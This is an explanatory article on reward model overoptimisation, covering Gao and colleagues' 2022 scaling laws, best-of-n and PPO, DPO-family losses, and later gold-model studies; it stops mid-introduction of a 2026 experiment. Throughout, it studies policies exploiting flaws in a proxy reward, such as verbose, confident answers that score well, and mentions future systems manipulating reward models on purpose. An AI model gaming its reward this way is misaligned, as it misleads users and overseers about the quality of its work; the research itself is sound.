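# Scaling laws for reward model overoptimisation, and whether they hold across alignment algorithms

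## Proxy reward, gold reward and distance from the starting model

Reward model overoptimisation can occur when developers train a language model to produce answers that score higher on a reward model, a second network that imitates people's choices between pairs of answers. At first the score and the real quality of the answers rise together, but past some point the score keeps rising while the quality falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

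*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) fitted curves to show how true quality changes with d, the distance from the starting model. True quality followed d(α − βd) when the researchers picked the best of many sampled answers and d(α − β log d) when they used reinforcement learning, where α sets the initial gain and β the later loss. Newer methods train on people's choices without a separate reward model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to three of them. Whether one law covers all these procedures depends partly on the evidence and partly on how we define the score, true quality, distance and "the same law".

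### How preference pairs train a reward model

Preference optimisation starts from comparisons, in which a language model produces two responses to a prompt x and a person marks the better one. The model that produces text is called a "policy", the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. The policy before any preference optimisation is the reference policy, π₀. It has usually already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is training on prompts paired with good answers.

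A comparison yields a winner but no number. To get numbers, most studies assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

p(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / ( exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) ) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73% and a lead of 3 about 95%. The reward model itself is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Writing y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, training minimises

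loss = − average of log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

which is ordinary logistic regression on reward gaps. The number that comes out is the proxy reward.

The formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference. This means raw scores from two reward models are not comparable. Gao and colleagues therefore shift each model's scores so that the reference policy averages zero, and all their curves start from the same point. If everyone prefers y₁ to y₂, the best-fitting gap is infinite, because no finite gap gives a probability of exactly 1. This problem is part of the motivation for one of the newer methods discussed below.

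### Two ways to raise the score

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to the same prompt from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It does not change the language model's weights. With n = 1, it is the same as sampling from the reference policy. As n grows, the average proxy reward of the kept response rises.

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeats a loop. The current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A learned value function estimates the expected score at each point in a response. Comparing the actual scores with these estimates gives each token (a word or piece of a word) an "advantage", which is positive if the token led to a better result than expected. An update then makes tokens with positive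 advantage more likely and the others less likely. This is called online training because the updated policy generates the next batch of responses.

PPO limits the size of each update using the ratio of a token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard objective, in which PPO maximises the smaller of two quantities: the ratio times the advantage, and the same product with the ratio clipped to the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, once a token with a positive advantage is 1.2 times as likely as before, raising its probability further gains nothing in that round. The original paper, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), states that maximisation without such a constraint would produce excessively large updates.

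The clip compares the new policy with the previous one and not with the reference policy, so many small steps can still carry the model a long way. To discourage that, developers often subtract a penalty for distance from the start:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π‖π₀)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The papers on direct alignment write it β, a letter reserved here for the fitted curves.)

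### KL divergence and d

KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference policy's:

KL(π‖π₀) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Because it is averaged over the optimised policy's own responses, responses that the policy has newly taken up count heavily, while those it has dropped hardly count.

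The horizontal axis of the fitted curves is d, the square root of KL. For small changes, KL behaves like a squared distance, so moving a policy twice as far in the same direction roughly quadruples KL and doubles d. Earlier in 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had found that reward grew roughly linearly in d during reinforcement learning, a result that Gao and colleagues compare with their own proxy scores at large distances. In *Lecture 9* of his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert describes Bai and colleagues' set-up as two preference models of 52 billion parameters, trained on separate halves of the data, one to optimise against and the other to check.

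For a policy trained with PPO, researchers have to estimate KL by sampling. For best-of-n there is a formula, and a short derivation. Rank all possible responses to a prompt by proxy reward and let u be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given one. For a single draw from the reference policy u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws it is the largest of n uniform numbers, which has density n·u^(n−1). The log ratio of the two densities is log n + (n − 1) log u, and the average of log u for the best of n draws is −1/n. Hence

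KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, the logarithm is 6.91 and the second term is 0.999, so the KL is 5.9 nats and d is about 2.4. For n = 60,000, the logarithm is 11.00 and the second term is almost 1, so the KL is 10.0 nats and d is about 3.2. Increasing n sixtyfold therefore raises the KL by only about four nats.

This formula does not depend on the reward model. A scorer that assigned each response a fixed but meaningless number would move the policy exactly as far from the starting model as a perfect scorer would, so KL measures the amount of selection but not its quality.

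The derivation also assumes that the n draws are all different, or nearly so. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula gives only an upper bound on the KL. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most choose the better output every time, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, whereas the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000 and grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. That probability must therefore be far below one in a million at n = 1,000, and far below one in 3.6 billion at n = 60,000. Long free-form answers will often meet this condition, but short factual ones may not. When they don't, the usual plots place best-of-n too far to the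 right.

### From the KL penalty to direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the penalised objective above and uses algebra to remove both the reward model and the reinforcement learning (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

Fix a prompt and a reward function r. The aim is to maximise the average, over responses drawn from π, of r(x, y) − λ log( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ). Dividing by −λ turns this into minimising the average of

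log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/λ

The reward can move inside the logarithm, where the denominator becomes π₀(y|x)·exp( r(x, y)/λ ). These products do not sum to 1 over all responses. Their sum is a number Z(x) that depends on the prompt, the reference policy and the reward but not on π, and dividing by it gives a proper probability distribution:

πᵣ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/λ ) / Z(x)

The remaining quantity to minimise is KL(π‖πᵣ) minus log Z(x). The KL term reaches its minimum of zero when π equals πᵣ, so πᵣ is the optimal policy. It is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward divided by λ. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy favours the higher-reward response by about 2.7 to 1 when λ = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 when λ = 0.1.

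This closed form is hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. DPO turns it around and solves for the reward:

r(x, y) = λ log( πᵣ(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + λ log Z(x)

Bradley–Terry needs only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the gap the terms with Z(x) cancel. The loss for training a reward model therefore becomes a loss for training the policy:

loss = − average of log σ( λ log( π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) ) − λ log( π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

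The quantity λ log( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) is the implicit reward. It replaces the reward model's score, so one network serves as both policy and reward model. Each training step makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones, giving more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. The loss doesn't require new responses from the model, so training runs offline on a fixed set of pairs.

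The equivalence with reinforcement learning concerns the end point of training. As Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) restate it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, the two optima coincide when Bradley–Terry fits the preferences perfectly and the reward model has reached the optimum of its own loss. Real runs stop early and cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses. The algebra gives no reason to expect both methods to follow the same path from start to finish, which is largely what an overoptimisation curve describes.

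### One loss with three shapes

DPO is one of a family of methods called direct alignment algorithms. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues write the general loss as the average of g(z), where g is a convex function and z is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The three methods in their experiments differ only in g.

| Method | g(z) | As the margin z grows |
|---|---|---|
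| DPO | log(1 + e^(−z)) | falls towards zero and never reaches it |
| IPO (identity preference optimisation) | (z − 1)² | reaches zero at z = 1, then rises again |
| SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) | max(0, 1 − z) | reaches zero at z = 1 and stays there |

The logistic loss keeps falling as the margin widens. The squared loss rises again if the margin overshoots a target, while the hinge loss stops changing once a pair's margin passes a threshold.

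Azar and colleagues proposed IPO because they were concerned about the logistic shape of the Bradley–Terry model. If one response in a pair always wins, the model requires an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy gives the loser zero probability whatever the value of λ, so the KL penalty has no effect. This is common with finite data. A response that people would prefer 80% of the time can easily win all of its few recorded comparisons, and with a single judgement per pair every preference looks unanimous. Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback suffers less because in practice the separate reward model underfits, which keeps its reward gaps finite.

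Their remedy, IPO, replaces the unbounded reward with the probability that the policy's response beats one drawn from a fixed comparison policy. IPO maximises this probability minus τ times the KL divergence. The optimum has the same exponential form as before, with the win probability in place of r, and the reweighting stays bounded because a probability cannot exceed 1. At the optimum, the gap between any two responses' log ratios equals the difference in their win probabilities divided by τ. IPO uses a squared loss to fit the gap to this target, and Azar and colleagues show that recorded wins and losses can replace the unknown probabilities without moving the minimum. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the sampled version, in which the target gap is 1/(2τ). The target in the general loss is 1/λ, so λ corresponds to 2τ.

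*3D-Properties* (2024) describes SLiC as applying a hinge loss to the raw log-probabilities of the two responses, without a reference policy, and adding a supervised term that raises the probability of the preferred response. The version in the scaling-law experiments applies the hinge to log ratios between the trained policy and the reference policy, and omits the supervised term. Its results therefore reflect the shape of the hinge loss more than the original SLiC method.

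The effect of λ also depends on the shape of g. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) show that the function's tail, its behaviour at large margins, governs how strongly the loss keeps the policy near the reference, and that the best λ can differ considerably between losses. They also point out that these losses constrain the policy using the dataset's responses, whereas KL is an average over the policy's own responses. Setting λ to 0.1 in two algorithms therefore does not put them at the same distance from the reference, so the distance on the horizontal axis has to be measured.

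### Gold reward, and why overoptimisation is not overfitting

A training log alone gives little sign that quality is falling, because the proxy reward rises as training optimises it. Detecting the fall requires a second measurement that training doesn't use. This is the gold reward, the score from whatever a study treats as the truth.

Human raters are the natural source of gold reward, but fitting a curve takes many points, and neighbouring points differ so little that each needs a large number of labels to measure precisely. Gao and colleagues therefore used a fixed, larger reward model in place of human raters. It labelled the comparisons used to train the smaller proxy models and scored the optimised policies. The 2024 study of direct alignment used GPT-4 as the judge and recorded win rates, the share of prompts on which GPT-4 chose the model's summary over the one in the dataset. "Gold"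 means only that the experiment treats a score as the true reward. A gold reward model is an imperfect copy of people's choices, so a curve that peaks at one distance under its scoring might peak at another under theirs.

Overoptimisation resembles overfitting because in both, one number improves while another gets worse. Lambert distinguishes them by what the two numbers measure. In overfitting, both measure performance on the same task, but accuracy rises on the training examples and falls on held-out ones. In overoptimisation, the model improves on the proxy, even for new prompts, but the proxy diverges from what people want. His example is verbose, confident answers that score well without being more helpful. To tell the two apart in practice, one can use the proxy to score the policy's answers to prompts it never trained on. If the score falls on those prompts, the policy has overfitted,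 and if it stays high while gold reward drops, the policy has overoptimised.

When a reward model overfits its training comparisons, the policy can exploit the resulting errors, so overfitting in the reward model can cause overoptimisation in the policy. Checking against a second reward model, trained on other comparisons from the same raters, catches errors of this kind but not a bias that all the raters share, such as a preference for longer answers. Overfitting and overoptimisation are even harder to separate in DPO, because the policy and the implicit reward are the same weights, fitted to the same fixed pairs. A falling win rate could come from memorised pairs, a faulty implicit reward, or both.

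### Four things "the law transfers" could mean

The claim that the 2022 law carries over from one algorithm to another can mean any of the following, and evidence for one meaning may be irrelevant to the others.

1. The same rise and fall. It would be enough to show that gold reward under the new algorithm peaks and then drops, by more than the noise, as KL grows.
2. The same formula. The 2022 curve would have to fit better than rival curves with equally many coefficients, preferably at distances held back from the fit.
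3. The same coefficients or the same peak. α and β, or the d at which gold reward is highest, would have to agree within error for two algorithms that share a reference policy, preference data and gold standard.
4. The same change of coefficients with scale. As the reward model grows, or the policy that doubles as one, α and β would have to follow the same trend in both algorithms.

Agreement on coefficients is the hardest to test, because neither gold reward nor d is measured on a scale that is comparable across methods. α and β depend on the units of the gold reward, so values fitted to a reward model's score cannot be compared with values fitted to a win rate. The value of d at which gold reward peaks does not depend on those units, but Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across algorithms. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward,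 which increases KL without affecting the proxy or gold score, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding almost no KL. Two algorithms could therefore exploit the same flaw in the same proxy to the same degree and still peak at different values of d.

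## The 2022 experiments with a fixed gold reward model

### A reward model in place of the raters

Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the gold reward. OpenAI had built it for InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3.

The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters. Before the experiments, the researchers fine-tuned each model for two passes over answers that people had written for InstructGPT. To build the preference data, they sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt and always marked the one with the higher gold score as the winner. They had also tried choosing the winner at random, with probabilities based on the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier.

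They generated 100,000 comparisons in this way and held back 10% of them to measure how well each reward model predicted unseen pairs. They trained the proxies, which ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the other 90,000. The researchers also trained two smaller proxies, but left them out because their accuracy was close to chance and they did not fit the trend. The trends with size therefore cover only models large enough to learn the task.

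"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" then optimised the policy against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, using PPO with mostly default settings and, outside one experiment, no KL penalty. Only PPO's own limit on each update then held the policy near its starting point, and KL rose more or less steadily during training. A single run can therefore trace a whole curve, because each stage of training has its own distance d, proxy reward and gold reward.

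Best-of-n needs no training, but it does need a great many samples. The obvious way to measure gold reward at n = 1,000 is to draw 1,000 responses, keep the one with the highest proxy reward, note its gold reward, and repeat the whole exercise until the average settles. The researchers used a cheaper estimator from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser. As OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains, one can draw N responses once, rank them by proxy reward from worst (1) to best (N), and average over every possible subset of size n:

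gold reward at n = Σ [ C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n) ] × (gold reward of the response with rank i)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The response with rank i is the highest-ranked in a subset of n if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it, which gives the numerator. With N = 4 and n = 2 there are six pairs. From lowest to highest rank, the four responses are the higher-ranked member of zero, one, two and three pairs, so their weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The same N samples can be used for every n up to N.

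The averages over many prompts are smooth, but single prompts are not. Gao and colleagues print the winning answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", from the 1.2B policy with a 12M proxy:

| n | Answer with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
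| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | A remark that things full of holes are for stirring | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in sedimentary rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water through | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward cannot fall as n grows, since a larger sample can only replace the winner with an answer that scores higher. The gold reward goes up and down. The riddle's usual answer is a sponge, but the answer at n = 30,000, a pothole, has the highest gold reward in the table. It is therefore the best answer by the experiment's standard, though few people would agree.

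### Putting the scores on one scale

The researchers shifted each reward model's scores so that the reference policy's average score was zero. They also divided the gold scores by their standard deviation, and kept this second step even though they later judged it unnecessary.

The spread of the proxy scores needed a separate correction. If two responses differ by 0.5 in gold reward, the better one should win about 62% of the time under Bradley–Terry, but the training label gives that win a probability of 1. A proxy trained on such labels produces score gaps that do not match the gold model's confidence. The researchers therefore multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen to minimise the prediction error on a validation set with soft labels. These labels record the gold model's probability for each pair instead of just the winner.

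Gao and colleagues applied this correction after the experiments. It makes no difference to best-of-n, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. It probably makes no difference to PPO either, since Adam, the optimiser used in training, is insensitive to the scale of the loss, though Gao and colleagues allow for slight differences in practice. With the correction, the gap between proxy and gold reward shows how far the reward the policy gets falls short of the reward the proxy predicts.

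### The two formulas and their peaks

With the scores on this footing, gold reward as a function of d followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Each formula has its own α and β, which Gao and colleagues fitted separately for each proxy. Both curves start at zero because of the recentring.

The first curve is a parabola. Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β. Putting that distance back into the formula gives the height of the peak:

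(α/2β) × (α − α/2) = α²/4β

Gold reward is back at its starting level at d = α/β, twice as far out as the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward curve is α − β − β log d. The slope is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). At that distance the bracket in the formula equals α − β(α/β − 1) = β, so the peak gold reward is β times the distance. Gold reward returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e (about 2.72) times the distance of the peak.

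For α = 1 and β = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, the results are:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 1 | 2.72 |
| KL at the peak | 1 nat | 7.4 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 0.5 | 1.36 |
| d where gold reward is back at zero | 2 | 7.39 |
| KL at that point | 4 nats | 54.6 nats |

For best-of-n, the peak would come at about n = 6 and the return to zero at about n = 150.

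The table does not show that reinforcement learning is the better method, because α and β measure different things in the two formulas. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope of the curve. In the reinforcement learning formula, log d is zero at d = 1, so α is the gold reward at a KL of 1 nat, whatever the value of β. Below d = 1, log d is negative, so the β term adds to the reward. Equal values of α would therefore not imply equal gains under the two methods.

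Past the peak, the best-of-n curve steepens in proportion to the extra distance, whereas the reinforcement learning curve steepens only with the logarithm of d. The reinforcement learning peak is also more sensitive to errors in β. A 1% error moves the best-of-n peak by about 1%, but it moves the reinforcement learning peak by about α/β per cent, or 2% in the example. If β were a quarter of α, the same error would move the reinforcement learning peak by 4%, and a 10% error would move it by about 30%.

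An appendix figure in the paper plots the maximum best-of-n gold score for each proxy, but its caption incorrectly gives the formula as α/2β, which is the distance at which the maximum occurs. The maximum itself is α²/4β. In the example above, the distance is 1 and the maximum is 0.5. The two are equal only when α = 2. The version that Gao and colleagues published at ICML in 2023 has the same caption, so predicting a peak score from the coefficients still requires replacing the caption's formula with α²/4β.

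### How the researchers chose the formulas

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different functional forms on all their curves, which covered a range of proxy sizes and amounts of data, rather than by deriving them from a theory.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They later ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve they had fitted to the earlier points predicted the new ones well. They call this a true advance prediction, which is fair because they had no data beyond 6 nats when they chose the formula. The extension is modest on the axis of the plots, though, where d goes from about 2.4 to 3.2.

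The reinforcement learning formula, which Rafailov and colleagues later reused, has weaker support. In the conference version, Gao and colleagues explain that they chose it after seeing all the data. They then fitted α and β to the low-KL part of each curve and checked the extrapolation against the rest. This tests the coefficients, but it doesn't independently test the formula's shape, because they had already seen the remaining points when they chose it.

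Its behaviour near the starting point is a known defect. As d approaches zero, −log d grows without limit, so the slope at the origin is infinite, and the first tiny step away from the reference policy would yield an unlimited gain per unit of distance. The authors say that the formula probably does not hold there. Gao and colleagues describe two alternatives that avoid the problem:

- d(α − β log(1 + d)) has a slope of exactly α at the origin. It extrapolated substantially worse to large distances. Replacing the 1 with a fitted constant would have added a third coefficient.
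- d(α − βd^γ), a power law, also has slope α at the origin, and again has a third coefficient. The best fits gave small values of γ.

The small values of γ explain why the logarithm works. When γ is close to zero, d^γ is approximately 1 + γ log d, and the power law becomes

d( (α − β) − βγ log d )

This is the reinforcement learning formula with different names for the coefficients. Setting γ = 1 in the same power law gives the best-of-n formula. The two 2022 laws are the ends of one family of curves, in which γ controls how quickly the loss sets in. Fitting this family to a new algorithm would show where its curve lies between the two ends, but would require estimating one more coefficient.

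The researchers had less success fitting the proxy reward. Under best-of-n it looks linear in d but is slightly concave, and a linear fit did not work well. When they fitted the gold formulas to the proxy scores, they obtained much lower values of β for best-of-n, as expected for a score that keeps rising. For both methods, however, these fits underestimated the proxy reward at large KL, where it eventually seems to grow roughly in proportion to d. The 2022 law therefore describes only gold reward, and a developer who has no gold reward cannot use a fitted proxy curve in its place.

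### Larger reward models and more comparisons

To measure the effect of reward-model size, Gao and colleagues held the policy at 1.2B parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, they could keep α the same for every proxy, so only β varied, and it followed a clean trend. Under both methods, β fell as the proxy grew.

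With α held constant, the fitted reinforcement learning curves for all proxies pass through the same point at a KL of 1 nat, because α is the gold reward at d = 1. The curves spread apart beyond that point, so a larger reward model would yield more gold reward than a smaller one only with further optimisation.

Because the peak formula contains an exponential, moderate changes in β cause large changes in the peak's position and height. With α fixed at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. At β = 0.3, the peak is at d = 10.3, with a height of 3.1. These values again only illustrate the formula. The intended practical use is to fit a few small proxies and predict the best gold reward that a larger one will reach. Smooth trends in the coefficients make this possible.

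The trend cannot continue indefinitely, because a straight line in the logarithm of model size reaches β = 0 at some finite size, and from that size on the formula has no peak. The experiment could not test how the trend bends before that point, because its largest proxy already had half as many parameters as the gold model.

The researchers also varied the amount of preference data, using a 12M proxy under both methods and, for best-of-n, all combinations of proxy size and data size. More comparisons gave higher gold reward and less overoptimisation, but α and β followed less clean trends than they did for model size, and the paper gives no formula relating them to the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) starts from this gap.

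Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster but did not cross the threshold noticeably earlier. Gao and colleagues note that this result contradicts other findings inside OpenAI, and they suspect it may be an artefact of their set-up.

They did rule out one explanation, that the small data sets simply gave the reward model too few training steps. They compared three reward models and measured their loss on held-out comparisons, where pure guessing gives log 2, or 0.693:

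| Training data | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

The second and third models trained for the same number of steps, one on new comparisons and the other on four passes over the same data. Only the model trained on new comparisons did clearly better than guessing, and the repeated passes did not change gold reward after optimisation.

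Reward model size and the amount of training data may affect overoptimisation only through the accuracy of the finished reward model. The researchers tested this idea by plotting validation loss against the gold reward at n = 1,000. They expected two proxies with equal loss to be equally robust, regardless of size and training data, but they describe the support for this as weak. If it were true, developers could estimate the risk of overoptimisation from validation loss, which they already have. Evidence from a different kind of reward model points the other way. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories and used them to supply preferences for online DPO. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on fixed pairs, but in seven of eight matched settings they led to a lower peak in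 gold-rated quality than judges that answered directly. The two kinds of judge also had different training objectives, so the reasoning may not be the cause.

### A larger policy

Gao and colleagues found little sign that a larger policy exploits the flaws in a reward model sooner. They compared 1.2B and 6B policies optimised against the same 12M proxy. The 6B policy began with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, which is unsurprising because its answers had less room to improve. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. A repeat with a 3B proxy gave similar results. The larger policy also had a lower KL after the same number of training steps.

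*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* offers a tentative explanation. One can view reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On that view, a larger policy supplies a better prior, meaning a better model of how people write answers, but does not put more pressure on the reward model.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested only two policy sizes and acknowledges that this is too few to establish a trend. Raychev and colleagues have since varied the policy from 0.6B to 8B parameters and the judge from 0.6B to 14B, under a fixed 32B gold evaluator. With judges that answered directly, a 4B policy continued to benefit from larger judges even when the judge was bigger than the policy. Both studies find that the size of the reward model or judge matters a good deal. Their coefficients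 can't be compared, however, because the later study used online DPO on creative writing and reports its results as ratings from pairwise contests.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty keeps the policy from exploiting the reward model by repeating the PPO runs with several penalty strengths, with the policy and the proxy both at 1.2B parameters. Penalised runs stopped moving away from the reference policy earlier, and their gold reward levelled off earlier. But the curves of gold reward against distance from the reference policy lay on top of each other, so in this experiment a developer could have reached any point on the curve by running PPO without a penalty and stopping at the right moment.

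At a given KL, runs with a KL penalty had a higher proxy reward than runs without one, but no higher gold reward. The penalty widened the gap between the two rewards, so the researchers set it to zero in all their other experiments.

Gao and colleagues have the least confidence in this result. In a comment on the summary that Gao posted as leogao on the Alignment Forum, one of them explained that "equivalent to early stopping" means only that the gold curves overlap. The commenter had no measurement to hand of how far a penalised policy is from an early-stopped one at the same KL, and repeated the paper's warning that the result is sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training run. Asked there for details, Gao and colleagues reported that the curves had not overlapped under some other settings, but had overlapped in experiments in other environments.

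One reader inferred from the proxy curves that penalised and unpenalised runs reach different policies, since their proxy rewards differ at the same KL, and that their gold rewards just happen to be equal. The reader argued that this overlap in gold reward should disappear with a very good proxy, which would nearly match the gold model, so that a higher proxy reward at a given KL would bring a higher gold reward. Gao and colleagues guessed in reply that the difference comes from the extra steps a penalised run needs to reach the same KL. Those steps may only add exploitation of the proxy, in which case the advantage in proxy reward would vanish instead as reward models improve. Nobody in the exchange had data to decide between the two predictions.

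Even without the explicit penalty, PPO's limit on each update implicitly penalises the distance between successive policies, which also slows the policy's movement away from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues write that they do not know why this implicit penalty appears to lead to less overoptimisation than the explicit one.

### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

The 2022 paper includes a small test of whether a law carries over between methods, since it applied best-of-n and PPO to the same reference policy, proxies and gold model. Gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. The formula and the location of the peak differed, and the rise and the fall both took far more KL with PPO.

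Part of the reason is that KL grows differently in each method. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In PPO without a penalty, each step starts from the policy produced by the previous step, and KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The distance d therefore grows roughly in proportion to training time, whether or not each step improves the answers.

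OpenAI reports that in its earlier work on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to get that far. It gives more improvement per nat at small KL divergences, but takes too much computation to be practical at large ones.

Gao and colleagues also plotted gold reward against proxy reward, which both methods directly increase, instead of against KL. The curves for best-of-n and PPO were much more alike on this plot, though not identical. At first, PPO needed a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to achieve the same gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward.

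The two methods can have different formulas in d and still exploit a proxy in much the same way. If proxy reward grew exactly in proportion to d under each method, and gold reward depended only on proxy reward, the two gold curves would have the same formula and differ only by a stretch of the horizontal axis. Their formulas differ, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. Both are only approximately true, since the proxy scores did not fit a straight line well and the plot of gold against proxy reward shows the small differences just described.

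As the proxy reward model grows, the coefficient β falls under both best-of-n and PPO, while α varies under best-of-n and can stay constant under PPO. Because α means different things in the two formulas, this difference may have little to do with the methods themselves.

Gao and colleagues told a reader that they put KL on the axis mostly because earlier work on reinforcement learning had used it to measure the amount of optimisation. Another reader suggested using the entropy of the policy's output, a measure of its variety. One of the researchers replied under leogao's post that entropy usually falls roughly in a straight line during training but fluctuates more than KL, and expected a graph against entropy to look similar, with more noise and a worse fit. KL compares different methods poorly but gives clean trends for a single method, and the researchers recommend it only for that purpose.

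### What the set-up leaves out

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation is that their experiment does not measure any mismatch between the labels and what people want, as when a rater picks an answer that only appears to do what they intended. It measures the harm from optimising a learned copy of the gold model instead of the gold model itself. In the forum discussion, they distinguish three gaps: between a reward model's training data and the responses it later scores, between the data and what the reward model learned from them, and between the data and human intent. The experiment covers the first two. They add that the third plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective.

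Replacing people with a model also affects how much overoptimisation the experiments detect. The proxies and the gold model are all GPT-3 models, so their errors may be correlated. If both overrate a certain kind of answer, a policy that produces more of it appears to improve. In the conference version, Gao and colleagues therefore say that their set-up gives only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and they expect the underestimate to worsen as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model. Some of the decline in β with proxy size may therefore reflect growing similarity to the gold model rather than greater robustness by human standards.

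"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" fits all its curves to results on the InstructGPT prompts, and mentions visually similar results on WebGPT. Most PPO settings were kept at their defaults, and the paper acknowledges that other settings could produce other trends. It derives a prediction for repeated rounds of data collection and training from the reinforcement learning formula, but does not run them. It also interprets α and β as separate kinds of Goodhart effect, without testing this.

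The policies in these experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. Gao and colleagues thought it entirely plausible that later systems could, and warned that the scaling laws may then break down.

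## Later gold-model experiments on data, noise and ensembles

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data raised gold reward, but they had no formula for the effect. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026, using the same gold-model design with a much larger gold model. Other groups have used this design or similar ones to study noisy labels and ensembles of reward models. Some have also asked whether a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set predicts how much a policy will overoptimise against it.

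### A formula for the amount of data

The 2026 experiments used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has 70 billion parameters, as the gold model, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The largest proxy was about a seventeenth the size of the gold model, compared with half in 2022. Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and sampled 600 responses to each from the reference policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They paired the responses to get 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all.

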